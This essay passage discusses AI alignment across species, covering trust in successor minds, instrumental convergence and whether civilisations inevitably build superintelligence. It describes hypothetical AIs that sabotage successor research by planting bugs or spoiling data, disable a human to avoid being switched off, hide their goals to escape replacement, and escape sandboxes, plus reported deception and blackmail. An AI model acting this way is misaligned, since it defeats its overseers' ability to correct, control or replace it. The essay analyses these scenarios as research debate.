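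### Trusting a smarter successor

If the difficulty of alignment lies in making a successor, an AI that builds a better AI should face it too.

*Vingean Reflection*, a report by Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares, examines this case. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety group, announced it in *New report* (2015). The report is named after the novelist Vernor Vinge, who stressed how hard it is to predict a mind smarter than one's own. If a maker could work out everything its successor would do, it would already be as smart as the successor. A maker of any species, or a machine, therefore has to judge a smarter successor in general terms. The programmers of the chess computer Deep Blue, for example, knew that it would try to win but didn't know what moves it would make. *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* (Soares and Fallenstein,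 2014) compares checking that a military drone obeys its rules of engagement with checking an artificial general who must run a whole war and will think of things that the checker never considered.

One might hope that a machine could at least trust a successor that reasons as it does. In formal logic even this is difficult. Imagine a machine that acts only when it can prove, from fixed axioms, that the action is safe. It is thinking of building a smarter machine with the same axioms and the same rule. It can't list everything the new machine will do, so it wants to argue as follows:

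1. The new machine will act only if it has proved that the action is safe.
2. Whatever these axioms prove is true.
3. So whatever the new machine does will be safe.

The second line is the problem because of Löb's theorem, which the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. It states that if a system of this kind can prove "if P is provable in this system, then P is true", it can also prove P. A machine that trusted all its own proofs of safety could therefore prove that blowing up the reactor is safe, and could prove the same of any other action. So a machine that reasons correctly cannot have this general trust in its own proofs, or in those of a successor with the same axioms.

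The obstacle leads to some odd behaviour. *Vingean Reflection: Open Problems*, a summary of a MIRI workshop, describes an agent that proves a difficult theorem, writes it in a notebook and comes back a week later. The agent can tell that it must have proved the theorem, but it cannot conclude that the theorem is true. Some agents with strict safety rules would even want to destroy themselves, because they cannot prove they will be safe tomorrow.

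Too much trust is also a problem. Suppose an agent has to press a button once, on any day it likes. Today it reasons that it need not press the button because tomorrow's version of itself will. It reasons the same way every day after that, so it never presses the button. Fallenstein and Soares (2014) call this the procrastination paradox in *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence*, and show that naive designs in their model can fall into it. The workshop summary describes designs that avoid both problems, though one of them still cannot trust an exact copy of itself about the decision it is making at that moment.

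This obstacle matters less than it once seemed to, because real machines will rarely prove that their actions are safe and because there are ways to avoid it. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) models agents that, like sensible people, have strong evidence for particular beliefs but no blanket confidence in all of them. Another way is to reason with probabilities. *Agent Foundations* had warned that many of the difficulties carry over into early versions of probabilistic logic, but *Logical Induction* (2016) describes a reasoner that does largely trust its future self. Given that it will later consider a statement more than 95 per cent likely, it assigns the statement a probability of at least about 95 per cent, even if it would otherwise think the statement improbable. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) sketches some first results on when agents that weigh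 probabilities and payoffs will keep their properties as they change themselves. In a comment under *Seeking Collaborators*, Demski reports having lost interest in the approach that runs into Löb's theorem.

Löb's theorem therefore does not show that successive minds can never trust each other. The point about prediction is more general, and using probabilities or holding modest beliefs does not remove it. Trusting a successor's beliefs is also different from trusting its goals. Abram Demski thinks results of this kind mainly help with trust between AIs whose values are already completely specified, and help less with whether humans can trust an AI. MATS's *Abram Demski* describes a research programme that tries to connect the two. One reasoner represents human scientific and philosophical progress, another represents AI progress, and the aim is to work out when the first should trust the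 second.

### Whether an AI would build its own replacement

Peter Salib, a law professor, argues in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* (2024) that if a smarter AI is dangerous to humans because alignment is hard, it is dangerous to a less capable AI for the same reason. He concludes that an AI able to build a smarter one would have good reason not to.

An AI may build a successor that works against it even if it copies its own objective, an ability that seems to give it a great advantage over human makers. Salib gives the example of a machine trained to produce paper clips. If the objective rewards each machine for the clips it makes itself, a successor with the same objective becomes a rival for the same steel. The machine could arrange for both of them to share a single objective, but training may have left it caring about something slightly different, such as bending metal. A better machine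 trained on that shared objective might find that casting clips is more efficient and come to care about casting. This would be an improvement by the original objective but a disaster by the first machine's standards, since all the metal would go into casting. The first machine can't copy what it really cares about either, because that is spread over billions of numbers that nobody, including the machine, can yet read.

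It would be less risky for a machine to run faster on better hardware, since its goals could stay as they are. Salib accepts this but suspects that even speed might change a mind's priorities. For example, a human brain running thousands of times faster would find conversation with ordinary people unbearably slow.

Whether an AI would hold back from building a successor also depends on the order in which it gains three abilities: noticing the danger, improving AI, and aligning the result. In three of the six possible orders, it learns to align a successor before it notices the danger, so it never has a reason to stop. In the other three, it holds back at some point until it can align what it builds. Salib thinks an AI would most likely notice the danger first, then learn to improve AI, then learn to align it, because most people can understand the danger, few can improve AI, and nobody has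 solved alignment. Salib therefore predicts that progress would level off around human ability, at least if the AIs could decide.

Developers already use AI models to help build the next ones, and a model's reluctance to help would matter only if it could refuse or obstruct the work. Salib suggests that a few AIs might coordinate to obstruct it by spoiling researchers' data or planting bugs in their code, though this would be alarming even if it saved humans. The argument also depends on the AI wanting to protect its own goals. An AI that mainly wanted to follow instructions would build its successor when told to.

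Unlike Salib, Yudkowsky and Soares think AIs able to improve themselves probably will, because being smarter helps with almost any goal. *Won't AIs fix their own flaws as they get smarter?*, part of the online supplement to their book, suggests that an AI produced by training might find out how to make a far more comprehensible one, which would give it an advantage its human makers lacked. A machine with a simple goal would find alignment easier still. However, an AI could not count on being able to undo an improvement that went badly because, as Salib observes in a reply to critics, a successor whose goals had drifted would not want to change back.

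Salib's argument is most useful as a test of consistency. Anyone who thinks alignment is hard for every maker should expect it to be hard for machines too, or explain why machines are different. The argument gives less reason to expect that progress will stop.

### Species that might escape

Which species, if any, would avoid even this wider problem? Any answer is guesswork.

A species whose values hardly changed would have no trouble with its own descendants. Inheritance might fix its values, or it might set up what Hanson describes as central powers strong enough to control change worldwide. In either case it would give up the chance to correct its mistakes, so if it had begun by approving of slavery, it would go on doing so. The species could still build a superintelligence with the wrong goals, because a machine would not inherit its biology, and it would have had no practice in dealing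 with minds unlike its own.

Very long lives would help only in part. With fewer births there are fewer new minds whose values could drift, and members who expect to live with the consequences may be more cautious. But longer lives also widen the age gap between the oldest and youngest members, so unless change slows in proportion, the oldest will find the youngest stranger than we find our grandchildren. The species could stop having young altogether, but it would lose whatever new minds would have thought of. Even then, its members might change so much that someone four thousand years old would share very little with the person they were at twenty.

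Exact copying seems the most promising way to avoid the problem, because a copy starts with the same values as the original. The two could still come into conflict if the original wants things for itself, such as its own survival or its own house, because the copy would want the same house. Copies would also share every blind spot, so if one missed a mistake, the others would probably miss it too. And an exact copy is no smarter than the original. To get a better mind, the species would have to change the copy, and would then need to know how the change had affected the copy's goals.

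## The views that the fear reflects human nature, or that intelligence brings good values

The arguments so far assume that a machine will have good goals only if its makers work to give it them. Some sceptics think people believe this because they are primates and expect a clever machine to behave like a clever primate. Others think any sufficiently intelligent mind would work out what is right and then do it. The two views are independent, and they have quite different consequences for other species.

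### Clever machines and ambitious primates

In Scientific American's *Don't Fear the Terminator* (2019), the neuroscientist Anthony Zador and the computer scientist Yann LeCun argue that we associate intelligence with wanting to be in charge because it helped our often violent primate ancestors win rank and have offspring. They define intelligence as the ability to gain knowledge and skills and use them to pursue a goal, and say it does not supply the goal. In their view, intelligence no more creates a wish to be in charge than horns do. Natural selection gave animals a survival instinct, but AI systems never went through it, so they can serve whatever goals people set.

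Zador and LeCun point out that female Asian elephants live in close, cooperative groups without clear dominance hierarchies, while the males often fight over mates. They also note that orangutans live mostly alone and that the females do not seek dominance. From these examples, they conclude that the urge to dominate is linked more to testosterone than to intelligence.

The psychologist Steven Pinker had made much the same argument in Popular Science's *We're told to fear robots* (2018), adapted from his book *Enlightenment Now*. Human reasoning happens to come with goals such as beating rivals and amassing resources, and Pinker thinks people mistake this fact about humans for a fact about intelligence. He thinks a designed mind might instead resemble the shmoos, comic-strip creatures that use their intelligence to cook themselves for people to eat.

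None of this contradicts the orthogonality thesis, since Pinker, Zador and LeCun all agree with Bostrom that intelligence does not determine what a mind wants. They disagree with him about what to expect from a machine with an ordinary goal, such as making paper clips. Pinker thinks the usual disaster stories refute themselves, because they require people clever enough to build an all-powerful machine but foolish enough to give it control of the world untested, and a machine that can rewire brains but can't tell what its makers meant. His objection about the makers has some force, though competition might lead sensible people to test too little. His objection about the machine is hard to reconcile with his own distinction between intelligence and goals, since a machine could understand what its makers meant without wanting to do it.

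The animals are good evidence that intelligence can exist without an urge to dominate, but one species can badly harm another without wanting to dominate it. People have cleared much of the orangutans' forest because they wanted the land to grow palm oil, not because they wanted to rule over orangutans.

LeCun's conclusion has not changed, as Forlini (2026) reports in the headline *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*. Web3天空之城 (2026), in *杨立昆：超级AI会夺权统治世界吗？*, presents his view that the cleverest people often have no wish to rule, but he now gives other reasons too. In October 2026 he told a meeting in Seoul that today's AI is not clever enough to control humanity, that progress will be gradual, and that with proper safety standards AI development is safer than building jets, according to 박 (2026), in *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박*. He blames recent incidents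 of rogue AI agents on leaky sandboxes, the enclosed environments meant to contain them, as Constantin (2026) reports in *'I think he's completely deluded'*. These points are about engineering and have little to do with primates, and those about safety standards and sandboxes imply that makers must work to keep a machine harmless.

### Wild and domesticated machines

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, disputes the premise that AI escapes natural selection. In 2023 he argued that AI systems already meet the biologist Richard Lewontin's three conditions for it: they vary, some do better than others, and later systems inherit features from earlier ones. He expects selection to make AI systems selfish because it has mostly produced selfish animals.

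The philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine?* (2024), reply that dogs meet the same three conditions. Breeders have made many breeds meek by killing aggressive dogs or stopping them from reproducing. In the wild, animals that look after themselves tend to leave more young, but under domestication people control which animals reproduce and can favour whatever traits they like. AI systems are domesticated in this sense for now, because companies decide which ones to develop and release. GPT-4 did not produce GPT-5 by competing with other language models and making slightly different copies of itself. AI development also differs from wild evolution because engineers borrow ideas from rival products and can redesign a system from scratch.

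Domestication does not guarantee safety. People have bred dogs to fight, and an army could select AI systems for killing. Breeding can also leave old instincts in place. Boudry (2025), in *The Selfish Machine*, a popular restatement of the argument, points out that thousands of years of domestication have not rid cattle, sheep and pigs of the instinct to save themselves.

Hendrycks expects competition to push companies into releasing deceptive, power-seeking systems, whatever anyone intends. Boudry and Friederich answer that flying and nuclear power became safer in competitive industries because customers cared about safety and regulators demanded it. They accept that AI is harder to regulate, since it has many more uses and its makers understand much less about how it works. But they argue that people can choose which systems to keep without fully understanding them, as plant breeders did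 for most of history, even though they knew nothing of genes and sometimes produced poisonous potatoes by accident.

The comparison with breeding is weakest for a machine that understands what its breeders are doing. A sufficiently aware AI might work out that its makers are looking for aggression and behave well until they have gone, which a dog can't do. Boudry and Friederich respond that only an AI that was already selfish would do this, so the argument assumes what it is supposed to explain. That is a fair reply to Hendrycks, who wants to explain where selfishness comes from, but an unselfish machine could also have a reason to hide its goals. If it cared only about chess, and knew that its makers meant to replace it with a machine that cared about draughts, it would help chess by hiding what it cared about. This is a case of instrumental convergence, which Boudry and Friederich deliberately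 leave out of their paper.

They agree with Hendrycks that blind selection could make AI systems very dangerous in one situation, where the systems have gone feral and are copying themselves without supervision and competing for resources. Even then, highly intelligent machines might plan their own descendants instead of leaving them to chance.

By the same reasoning, Boudry is more wary of intelligent aliens than of AI, because natural selection would almost certainly have shaped the aliens. Yudkowsky and Soares consider AI the greater danger, because they think kindness is more likely in an alien society than in an AI. Both rankings are guesses, since no one has observed an alien civilisation.

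### A reason to survive without an instinct

Zador and LeCun's article led to an online argument with other researchers, preserved as *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*. *Fetch The Coffee!* quotes the reply of the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who described a robot rewarded only for fetching coffee. There is a small chance that a human will switch the robot off, and the robot has a button that switches off the human. The best plan for getting the coffee includes pressing the button, so this robot, like Omohundro's chess-playing one, would protect itself even without a survival instinct.

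A little arithmetic shows what this result depends on. Suppose the robot can fetch N cups over its working life, and the human has a probability q of switching it off before it starts. Suppose also that pressing the button costs the robot the equivalent of c cups, perhaps because its makers added a penalty. Then:

expected cups if it leaves the button alone = (1 − q) × N

expected value if it presses the button = N − c

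The robot does better by pressing whenever c is less than q × N. In Russell's version the robot loses nothing by pressing, so any chance of interruption is enough. Suppose instead that q is 1 in 100 and c is one cup. A robot that wants one cup leaves the human alone, because it expects to lose only a hundredth of a cup by doing so. A robot that wants ten thousand cups expects to lose a hundred, so it presses.

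The reply therefore applies only to a machine whose goal lasts long enough, or reaches widely enough, that an interruption would seriously hinder it. The machine must also represent the human, the switch and the button. An ordinary chess program meets neither condition, since it works on one game at a time and represents only the board. The robot would also not press the button if its goal gave enough weight to the human's welfare, because c would then be very large.

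Makers who built only machines with short, narrow goals would avoid much of the problem. Boudry asks whether future AIs should have any life goals of their own, and has come to think that talk of AI "goals" is misleading. But Boudry and Friederich expect developers to have strong incentives to build machines that understand their own situation, because these will be more powerful. Developers will probably also have strong incentives to build machines with lasting goals, because a machine that can run a factory for years is worth more than one whose goals last only a day.

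The sceptics are right that a machine need not crave power as an ambitious chimpanzee does, but Russell's robot doesn't crave it either. The origin of a fear also doesn't settle whether it is justified. People may have evolved to fear snakes, for example, but some snakes are venomous.

Zador and LeCun speculate that if we had evolved from orangutans or elephants, we might not see a link between intelligence and dominance as inevitable. A solitary species, with no experience of chiefs or rebellions, might never imagine machines taking over. That would spare it a pointless worry if Zador and LeCun are right, but leave it in more danger than we are if Russell is right, because it might build the coffee robot without considering the risk. It could still discover the danger from the arithmetic, which doesn't depend on primate psychology, or by thinking about fire, which spreads without any desire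 to dominate.

### Three premises about right and wrong

The hope that intelligence brings good values would, if correct, remove the danger of badly motivated machines for every species at once. It needs three premises:

1. There are moral facts that hold for every mind, whatever that mind happens to want.
2. Any sufficiently intelligent mind can find them.
3. Any mind that finds them will act on them.

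The mathematician Olle Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, calls this combination the Moral Realism Tall Order. Philosophers call the first premise moral realism and the third a strong form of moral internalism. Dung, in *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?* (2024), cites a survey of specialists in the foundations of ethics in which about 65 per cent accepted or leaned towards realism and about 41 per cent did so for internalism. If the two opinions were independent, about 27 per cent would hold both. Dung thinks realists are especially likely to reject internalism, so the real share is presumably lower.

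In *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, Müller and Cannon (2021) attack the usual argument that AI threatens human survival, though they do not directly defend the three premises. The usual argument combines the claim that a superintelligence would escape human control with the orthogonality thesis. They think "intelligence" means something different in each. A machine needs general intelligence to escape control, and this includes the ability to step back from a task and consider the wider world. The orthogonality thesis is plausible only for instrumental intelligence, the ability to find good means to a fixed goal.

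Müller and Cannon imagine a vastly improved version of AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go. In the usual story, this machine can work out that it will not win if someone turns it off, that it could rob a bank to bribe its opponent, and that killing all humans would improve its chances. Yet it never works out that some things are more important than winning at Go. Müller and Cannon see no reason why its thinking should stop there. They argue that if it can't think beyond the board, it is no threat, and if it can, it should also be able to ask whether its goal is a good one, as people do.

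Häggström agrees that it could ask, but thinks it would judge the answer by its present goal, as the machine that made heaps of 91 did. A machine that cares only about Go would take "killing all humans is bad" to mean that killing them would lead to fewer wins. That claim is false, and a more intelligent mind is less likely to believe false claims.

Such a machine could still change its goal if the change served its existing goal. In Häggström's example, a stronger AI whose goal is to preserve ecosystems captures a machine whose only goal is to make more paper clips exist. The AI offers to build and maintain a mountain-sized heap of 10¹⁷ paper clips if the machine adopts its goal, and threatens to destroy the machine and every paper clip it comes across if the machine refuses. The machine accepts because this will result in more paper clips.

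Häggström is highly sceptical of moral realism, the first premise, but admits that the reply to Müller and Cannon is slightly circular. The reply assumes that a very intelligent mind can keep a goal like making paper clips, which anyone who accepts all three premises would deny. A separate objection to the second premise is that evolution might have given us our moral beliefs whether or not they were true.

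Dung grants the first two premises for the sake of argument but rejects the third in the form the argument needs. Dung's example is a professor of ethics who gives excellent moral advice and feels no pull to follow it. Strict internalists hold that a sincere moral judgement always motivates, so they would say that the professor does not sincerely judge anything to be wrong. But this only restricts what counts as a moral judgement, and the professor would behave the same way. A superintelligence could likewise explain why killing is wrong while turning everyone into paper clips. Internalists would deny that it had made a real moral judgement, but it would be just as dangerous. Müller and Cannon had considered the possibility of moral insight without motivation and replied that anyone who relies on it needs to argue for it. Dung's example partly provides that argument.

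A more modest version of the hope, which Dung discusses, comes from the philosopher Peter Railton. He suggests that moral sensitivity and other kinds of understanding develop together, so a machine without moral sensitivity would be worse at much else. The cognitive deficits of psychopaths are some evidence for this. In a short summary of the paper, Dung adds the computer scientist Scott Aaronson's observation that very few of the great scientists and intellectuals of the twentieth century supported Nazism. But all of this evidence comes from human brains, and applying it to every possible mind repeats the mistake of the pebble-sorters, who judged all minds by themselves and their relatives.

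Evidence from AI systems counts against the view that intelligence brings good values, though not decisively. Developers can train a system to pursue almost any score, and when the score is badly chosen, a very capable game-playing system may go round in circles indefinitely to collect points. Dung leaves open whether every kind of score could also produce a machine that can handle the full range of complex real-world tasks.

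### A machine that has to learn its own goal

In *Superintelligence as superethical*, Petersen (2016) offers a route to good machines that starts from the difficulty of stating even a simple-sounding goal, rather than from moral facts. A machine told to maximise paper clips would need to know whether staples count, whether a clip can be too small to hold paper, and whether something is still a paper clip when there is no paper left. Nobody can program all the answers in advance, so the machine has to learn what its final goal is.

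A machine that learns its final goal needs a standard for judging whether it has learned the goal correctly. If that standard is another goal, then the other goal was really the final one. Petersen's solution is to use coherence as the standard, so the machine looks for the version of its goal that fits best with everything else it believes and wants.

A coherent agent must also be consistent over time. Petersen borrows the philosopher Sharon Street's character Hortense, who cares about all pain except pain on future Tuesdays. Hortense books painful surgery for a Tuesday to save money on anaesthetic. She knows she will be horrified on the day and cancel, so she has to hire thugs to drag her to the hospital. A sensible agent treats its future self as a partner. Software that can copy itself has no sharp line between its future self and its descendants, so it should treat its descendants as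 partners too.

Petersen then argues that if the machine expects its successors to carry on its goals, it should see itself as carrying on the goals of its predecessors, including the people who designed it. It would ask why they wanted paper clips and conclude that they wanted useful ones. Since there is no sharp line between its designers and other people either, it would try to make everyone's goals fit together. Petersen thinks this is plausibly what ethical reasoning is.

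The backward step is the hardest to accept, because wanting one's successors to share one's goals does not commit anyone to sharing the goals of their predecessors. A woman who finds out that her parents had her so that someone would run the farm can still coherently become a dentist. Petersen acknowledges the argument's weaknesses, and puts the chance that superintelligences will automatically be ethical at about 30 per cent. The argument also fails for a goal simple enough to program directly, such as making as many objects as possible of one exact shape and alloy.

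If the argument worked, it would also help other species. A machine built by the pebble-sorters would work out what they had been trying to do and start making heaps with a prime number of pebbles. It would then have to take account of everyone else's goals, including those of creatures that want the pebbles for something else.

### Machines with better values than their makers

Petersen's machine starts from its makers' goals, but a machine that discovered moral facts might have to reject those goals. If all three premises are true, no species needs to fear a machine with bad goals, but its machine may reject the species' own goals. For example, the pebble-sorters' machine would presumably discover that prime-numbered heaps don't matter and use the stones for something better.

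Humans might fare no better. Häggström recalls Bostrom's example of a universe in which only the balance of pleasure over pain matters. A superintelligence that knew this would turn all the matter it could into whatever arrangement feels the most pleasure per kilogram. Human brains are a poor use of matter by that standard, so it would kill us. Bostrom suggested a compromise: the machine would leave us the Milky Way and convert about a hundred billion other galaxies. But its makers could insist on this only if they could choose the machine's values, and the three premises rule that out.

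Whether such a machine is misaligned depends on what its makers would want on reflection. If moral facts motivate every mind intelligent enough to grasp them, they should also motivate any makers who could grasp them. Pebble-sorters who thought hard enough would then lose interest in pebbles, as their machine already had. But they might need to become far more intelligent to follow the reasoning, and, as with Conitzer's ants, it is unclear whether their wishes after such a change would still be their own.

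Häggström also describes a position between full convergence and none, following a suggestion by Stuart Armstrong. A machine's goal might drift as it reflects, until it settles on one of a handful of possible goals. If the orthogonality thesis holds, it could settle on almost any goal, and if the three premises hold, it would always settle on the same one. In the intermediate case, the makers' task would be to start the machine close to a good goal. Machines from different planets could then end up with more in common with each other than with the species that built them.

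Häggström concludes that uncertainty about the premises lowers the risk from AI without removing it. Moral facts, if there are any, would be the same on every planet, so the three premises would hold for every civilisation or for none. Someone who thinks they have a 30 per cent chance of being true should therefore see a 30 per cent chance that every species would get good machines without alignment work, rather than expect three species in ten to get them this way.

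## Whether every technological species would build a superintelligence

A species that never builds a superintelligence never has to align one, whatever is true of moral facts or mach
motives. The usual arguments that every long-lasting technological species would become able to build one, and would then do so, were made with humans in mind, and some of them apply to non-human species much better than others do.

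### The case for inevitability

Vinge (1993), in *Technological Singularity*, argued that if people can create minds greater than their own, they will. He said work would continue even if every government understood and feared the danger, because each advance in automation brings such a large economic, military or even artistic advantage that a ban only ensures that someone else gets there first. He attributed this to the possibilities inherent in technology and to "humans' natural competitiveness". The technological possibilities would be the same on any planet, but another species might be less competitive.

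*The Future of Humanity* (Bostrom, 2009) gives a version of the argument that does not depend on rivalry. Its Technological Completion Conjecture is that, unless scientific and technological effort effectively ceases, people will obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could provide. General progress makes neglected routes to a capability easier, until even a tiny effort is enough to complete one. Bostrom notes that the conjecture could be false if some technology is physically possible but too difficult for any amount of effort, or if people continue research indefinitely without developing something they could have developed. He also points out that people may have a capability without using it.

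Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) go further in *The future of AI is already written*. They think that physical limits and economic incentives have already fixed roughly which technologies humanity will develop and in what order. They compare humanity to a stream running into a valley, which barriers can delay but not stop. The three run Mechanize, a start-up that aims to automate the whole economy, and their conclusion is about machines that can replace workers in every job. Such machines need not be superintelligent, but a civilisation that had built them would presumably be well on the way to superintelligence.

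Barnett and his co-authors draw much of their evidence from simultaneous inventions. In 1886 Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France independently discovered the same way to extract aluminium. Hans von Ohain in Germany and Frank Whittle in Britain first ran their jet engines within about a month of each other in 1937. Lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for almost identical telephones on the same day in 1876. Barnett and his co-authors also compare the Aztecs with the Spanish. After more than ten thousand years apart, both peoples had irrigated farming, cities laid out on rectangular grids, currency, the concept of zero, tax officials and standing armies.

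They also list failed attempts to hold technology back. Catholic monarchs licensed and censored printing but could not stop the growth of Protestantism. Britain banned the export of industrial machinery, but smugglers carried the designs abroad. In the 1990s the United States tried to restrict strong encryption and gave up within five years.

Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, extends the idea to other planets in his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*. He writes that powerful AI was probably inevitable once humans invented the transistor, and arguably once they controlled fire. The essay begins with a scene from the film *Contact* in which an astronomer says she would ask aliens how they survived their technological adolescence. Near the end, Amodei imagines humanity's story repeating on "thousands of worlds", where a species learns to use tools, industrialises,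 survives nuclear weapons and finally turns sand into machines that think.

Amodei says he can imagine this, and his reasons for thinking it true of Earth depend mostly on local conditions. He argues that if one company held back, others would build the machine nearly as fast, and that if every democracy stopped, authoritarian states would carry on. The claim would need a different argument for a planet without rival companies or states.

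### What the history can show

Simultaneous inventions are good evidence that once the ingredients of an invention exist, someone soon combines them, but much weaker evidence that every society will acquire those ingredients. Although Hall and Héroult worked on different continents, they used the same chemistry and the same kind of electrical equipment.

The Aztecs and the Spanish had no such shared science, which makes them a better test. But they were one species, with the same hands, the same capacity for language and much the same interest in rank, so we can learn about humans from the similarities between their societies, but very little about other species.

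Barnett and colleagues give one example that crosses a wide evolutionary gap, the similar camera-like eyes that vertebrates and cephalopods (the group that includes octopuses) evolved independently. Farming crosses an even wider gap in behaviour, because both humans and ants do it. The philosopher Rachell Powell pointed out on the physicist Sean Carroll's podcast that ants domesticate both fungi and animals. But ants have not developed copper smelting, so a species can evolve an early step on the human path without taking the next one.

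The failed bans are also weaker evidence than they seem, because printing presses, industrial machinery and encryption already existed when governments tried to restrict them. Those governments were trying to stop a known technique from spreading, whereas a species that refuses to build a superintelligence has to prevent the first one. Human cloning is a closer comparison. Barnett and his co-authors accept it as a counterexample, though a weak one, because cloning has been feasible for only about a generation and they think it would take decades or centuries to give anyone a serious advantage.

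### Steering and collective agency

Luke Drago, a co-founder of the AI start-up Workshop Labs, compares the Mechanize view to John Calvin's doctrine that God decides who is saved before they are born. His *Technocalvinism* gives examples of techniques that people knew but did not use, or had and then lost. Mesoamerican children played with wheeled toys, but adults never put carts on the long paved roads they built. The Incas carried goods on llamas' backs rather than in carts. Greek craftsmen made a geared device for tracking the heavens in the second century BC, and nobody made anything as complex again until at least the fourteenth century AD.

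Drago's main example of deliberate steering is renewable energy. It could not compete with coal and oil at first, so governments and investors funded it until it could. Barnett and his co-authors would reply that energy is an easy case, because one source can substitute for another. They think the real test is a technology that has no substitute and gives whoever has it an overwhelming advantage, such as nuclear weapons. Drago objects that this makes the theory unfalsifiable. If a technology never arrives, the theory's defenders can say that it offered no decisive advantage, and if it arrives late, they can say that it was always going to arrive.

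These examples count against the claim that inventions come in a fixed order. They matter less to the claim that every civilisation eventually acquires the same inventions, since wheels are now common in Mexico City. Drago argues mainly that people can steer the near-term order of development. That could still make alignment easier, for instance if a species learned to inspect artificial minds before it learned to make powerful ones.

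One of Drago's proposals is to build tools that are each superhuman in one narrow field, like AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. A species that got most of what it wanted from such tools would have less reason to build a general mind, and might stop short of superintelligence. Barnett and his co-authors doubt that tools can keep up, because a cleaner with a better vacuum still has to be in the room, while a factory can make a thousand robots to clean a thousand rooms. The remaining temptation would depend on how much a general mind adds to a large collection of narrow ones, which nobody knows yet.

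The comparison to a stream also depends on nobody being in charge. That describes most of human history fairly well, because rival states and companies have made most of the decisions. But a species can become better at acting together, through better institutions and better ways of checking that others are keeping their promises. A species that could act as a single agent might choose among technologies much as a person chooses among careers. It might still choose to build a superintelligence, but competition would not have forced it to.

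### The arithmetic of "eventually"

The word "eventually" does much of the work in these arguments. Suppose a species is able to build a superintelligence, and the chance that some member does so in any given decade is p. Then:

chance of still abstaining after n decades = (1 − p)ⁿ

| Chance of building, per decade | After 1,000 years | After 10,000 years | After 100,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|
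| 1 in 100 | 37% | 0.004% | effectively zero |
| 1 in 1,000 | 90% | 37% | 0.005% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 99% | 90% | 37% |

If a species' chance of building a superintelligence in any decade were ten times smaller, it would go about ten times longer without building one. But if that chance stays constant, however small, the species will eventually build one. To abstain for good, it needs the chance to fall towards zero fast enough. If the chance starts at 1 in 100 per decade and halves every century, the species has an 86 per cent chance of never building a superintelligence. If the chance falls more slowly, to a half of 1 per cent in the second decade, a third of 1 per cent in the third, and so on, the species is mathematically certain to build one eventually. But it would still have an 81 per cent chance of not having built one after ten billion years, by which time most stars like the Sun would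 have burned out.

Bostrom's reasoning about neglected routes suggests that the chance of someone building a superintelligence would normally rise over time. As computers improve and knowledge of brains accumulates, a project that once needed a government might need only a laboratory, and later only a hobbyist. A species that chose not to build one would therefore have to watch its members more and more closely, stop much of its other research, or change so that hardly anyone wanted to build one.

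The formula also assumes that every species has the same chance, which is probably wrong. Suppose that half of the species able to build a superintelligence never will, because they have a settled aversion to artificial minds, while the other half have a 2 per cent chance of building one each decade. The average chance in the first decade is 1 per cent, as in the top row of the table. But after ten thousand years, half of all the species still have not built one, even though virtually all the others have. An average chance is therefore not enough to show that every species builds a superintelligence.

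A species might also die out before it builds a superintelligence. If it has a chance b of building one in each decade and a chance d of dying out, and the two can't happen in the same decade, the chance that it builds one before dying out is b / (b + d). When both chances are 1 in 100, half of all such species build one. If the chance of dying out is 1 in 1,000 and the chance of building stays at 1 in 100, about 91 per cent build one.

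By the same arithmetic, three decades without a cloned human are only weak evidence about whether the taboo on cloning is strong. That outcome would be 97 per cent likely if the chance of a human being cloned were 1 per cent per decade, and still 51 per cent likely if it were 20 per cent.

### Human restraint in 2025 and 2026

Humans are the only species known to have come close to deciding whether to build a superintelligence. In October 2025 campaigners published the *Statement on Superintelligence*, a petition against rushing to build one. That month, Barnett and his co-authors ended their essay by inviting software engineers to help accelerate what they considered inevitable.

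Three months later Amodei set out at length how AI could go catastrophically wrong, and mentioned deception and blackmail among the behaviours that developers had already seen. He still called the idea of stopping AI, or even substantially slowing it, "fundamentally untenable". He proposed instead that democracies deny authoritarian states advanced chips and chipmaking equipment for a few years. The democracies could then use their lead to build powerful AI more carefully, with common rules for their own companies. Amodei said that American policymakers had largely rejected even this narrower restraint, and he blamed the trillions of dollars a year that AI could earn.

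Amodei mentions smaller acts of restraint by companies that accepted commercial costs to stop their models from helping bioterrorists, and by legislators who passed the first modest safeguards. But these measures are meant to help people build the machines more safely, and none would keep a species from ever building them.

Drago thinks individuals had unusual influence at this stage because very few people could advance the technology. He cites one researcher who turned down a billion-dollar offer from Meta. If so, a small number of refusals could have slowed the work considerably. But that influence shrinks as building gets easier, and Amodei reports that AI was already writing much of Anthropic's code and speeding up work on the next models.

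All of these writers have an interest in the outcome. Mechanize was recruiting, Anthropic sells AI models, and Drago's company makes AI meant to keep people economically useful. Drago points out that people who call something inevitable often work hard to bring it about, as Marx did when he wrote a pamphlet calling for the revolution he had predicted. That is a reason to be suspicious of the claim, but it doesn't refute it, because people can hasten an event that would happen anyway.

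The episode fits Vinge's prediction well, since people who feared the technology kept building it and cited their rivals as the reason. It cannot show whether intelligent species in general would behave this way or only competitive ones, and two years is very short compared with the timescales in the table.

### Species that never get that far

Some intelligent species may never face the decision because they never develop advanced technology. The palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould argued that if we could replay the tape of life, evolution would probably not produce anything like a human. Kevin Kelly writes on his website The Technium that, on this view, if technology is an extension of evolution, we should not expect anything in culture to be inevitable either.

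*Convergent minds* notes that Gould's argument was mainly about animal bodies, and minds may be more predictable. Crows and apes both use tools and solve unfamiliar problems, though their last common ancestor lived more than 300 million years ago. Powell told Carroll that complex brains evolved separately in arthropods, cephalopods and vertebrates, and that bees can learn abstract concepts such as sameness and transfer them from one sense to another. This evidence partly avoids the problem of reasoning from a single case, because we could exist to ask the question even if intelligence had evolved only once.

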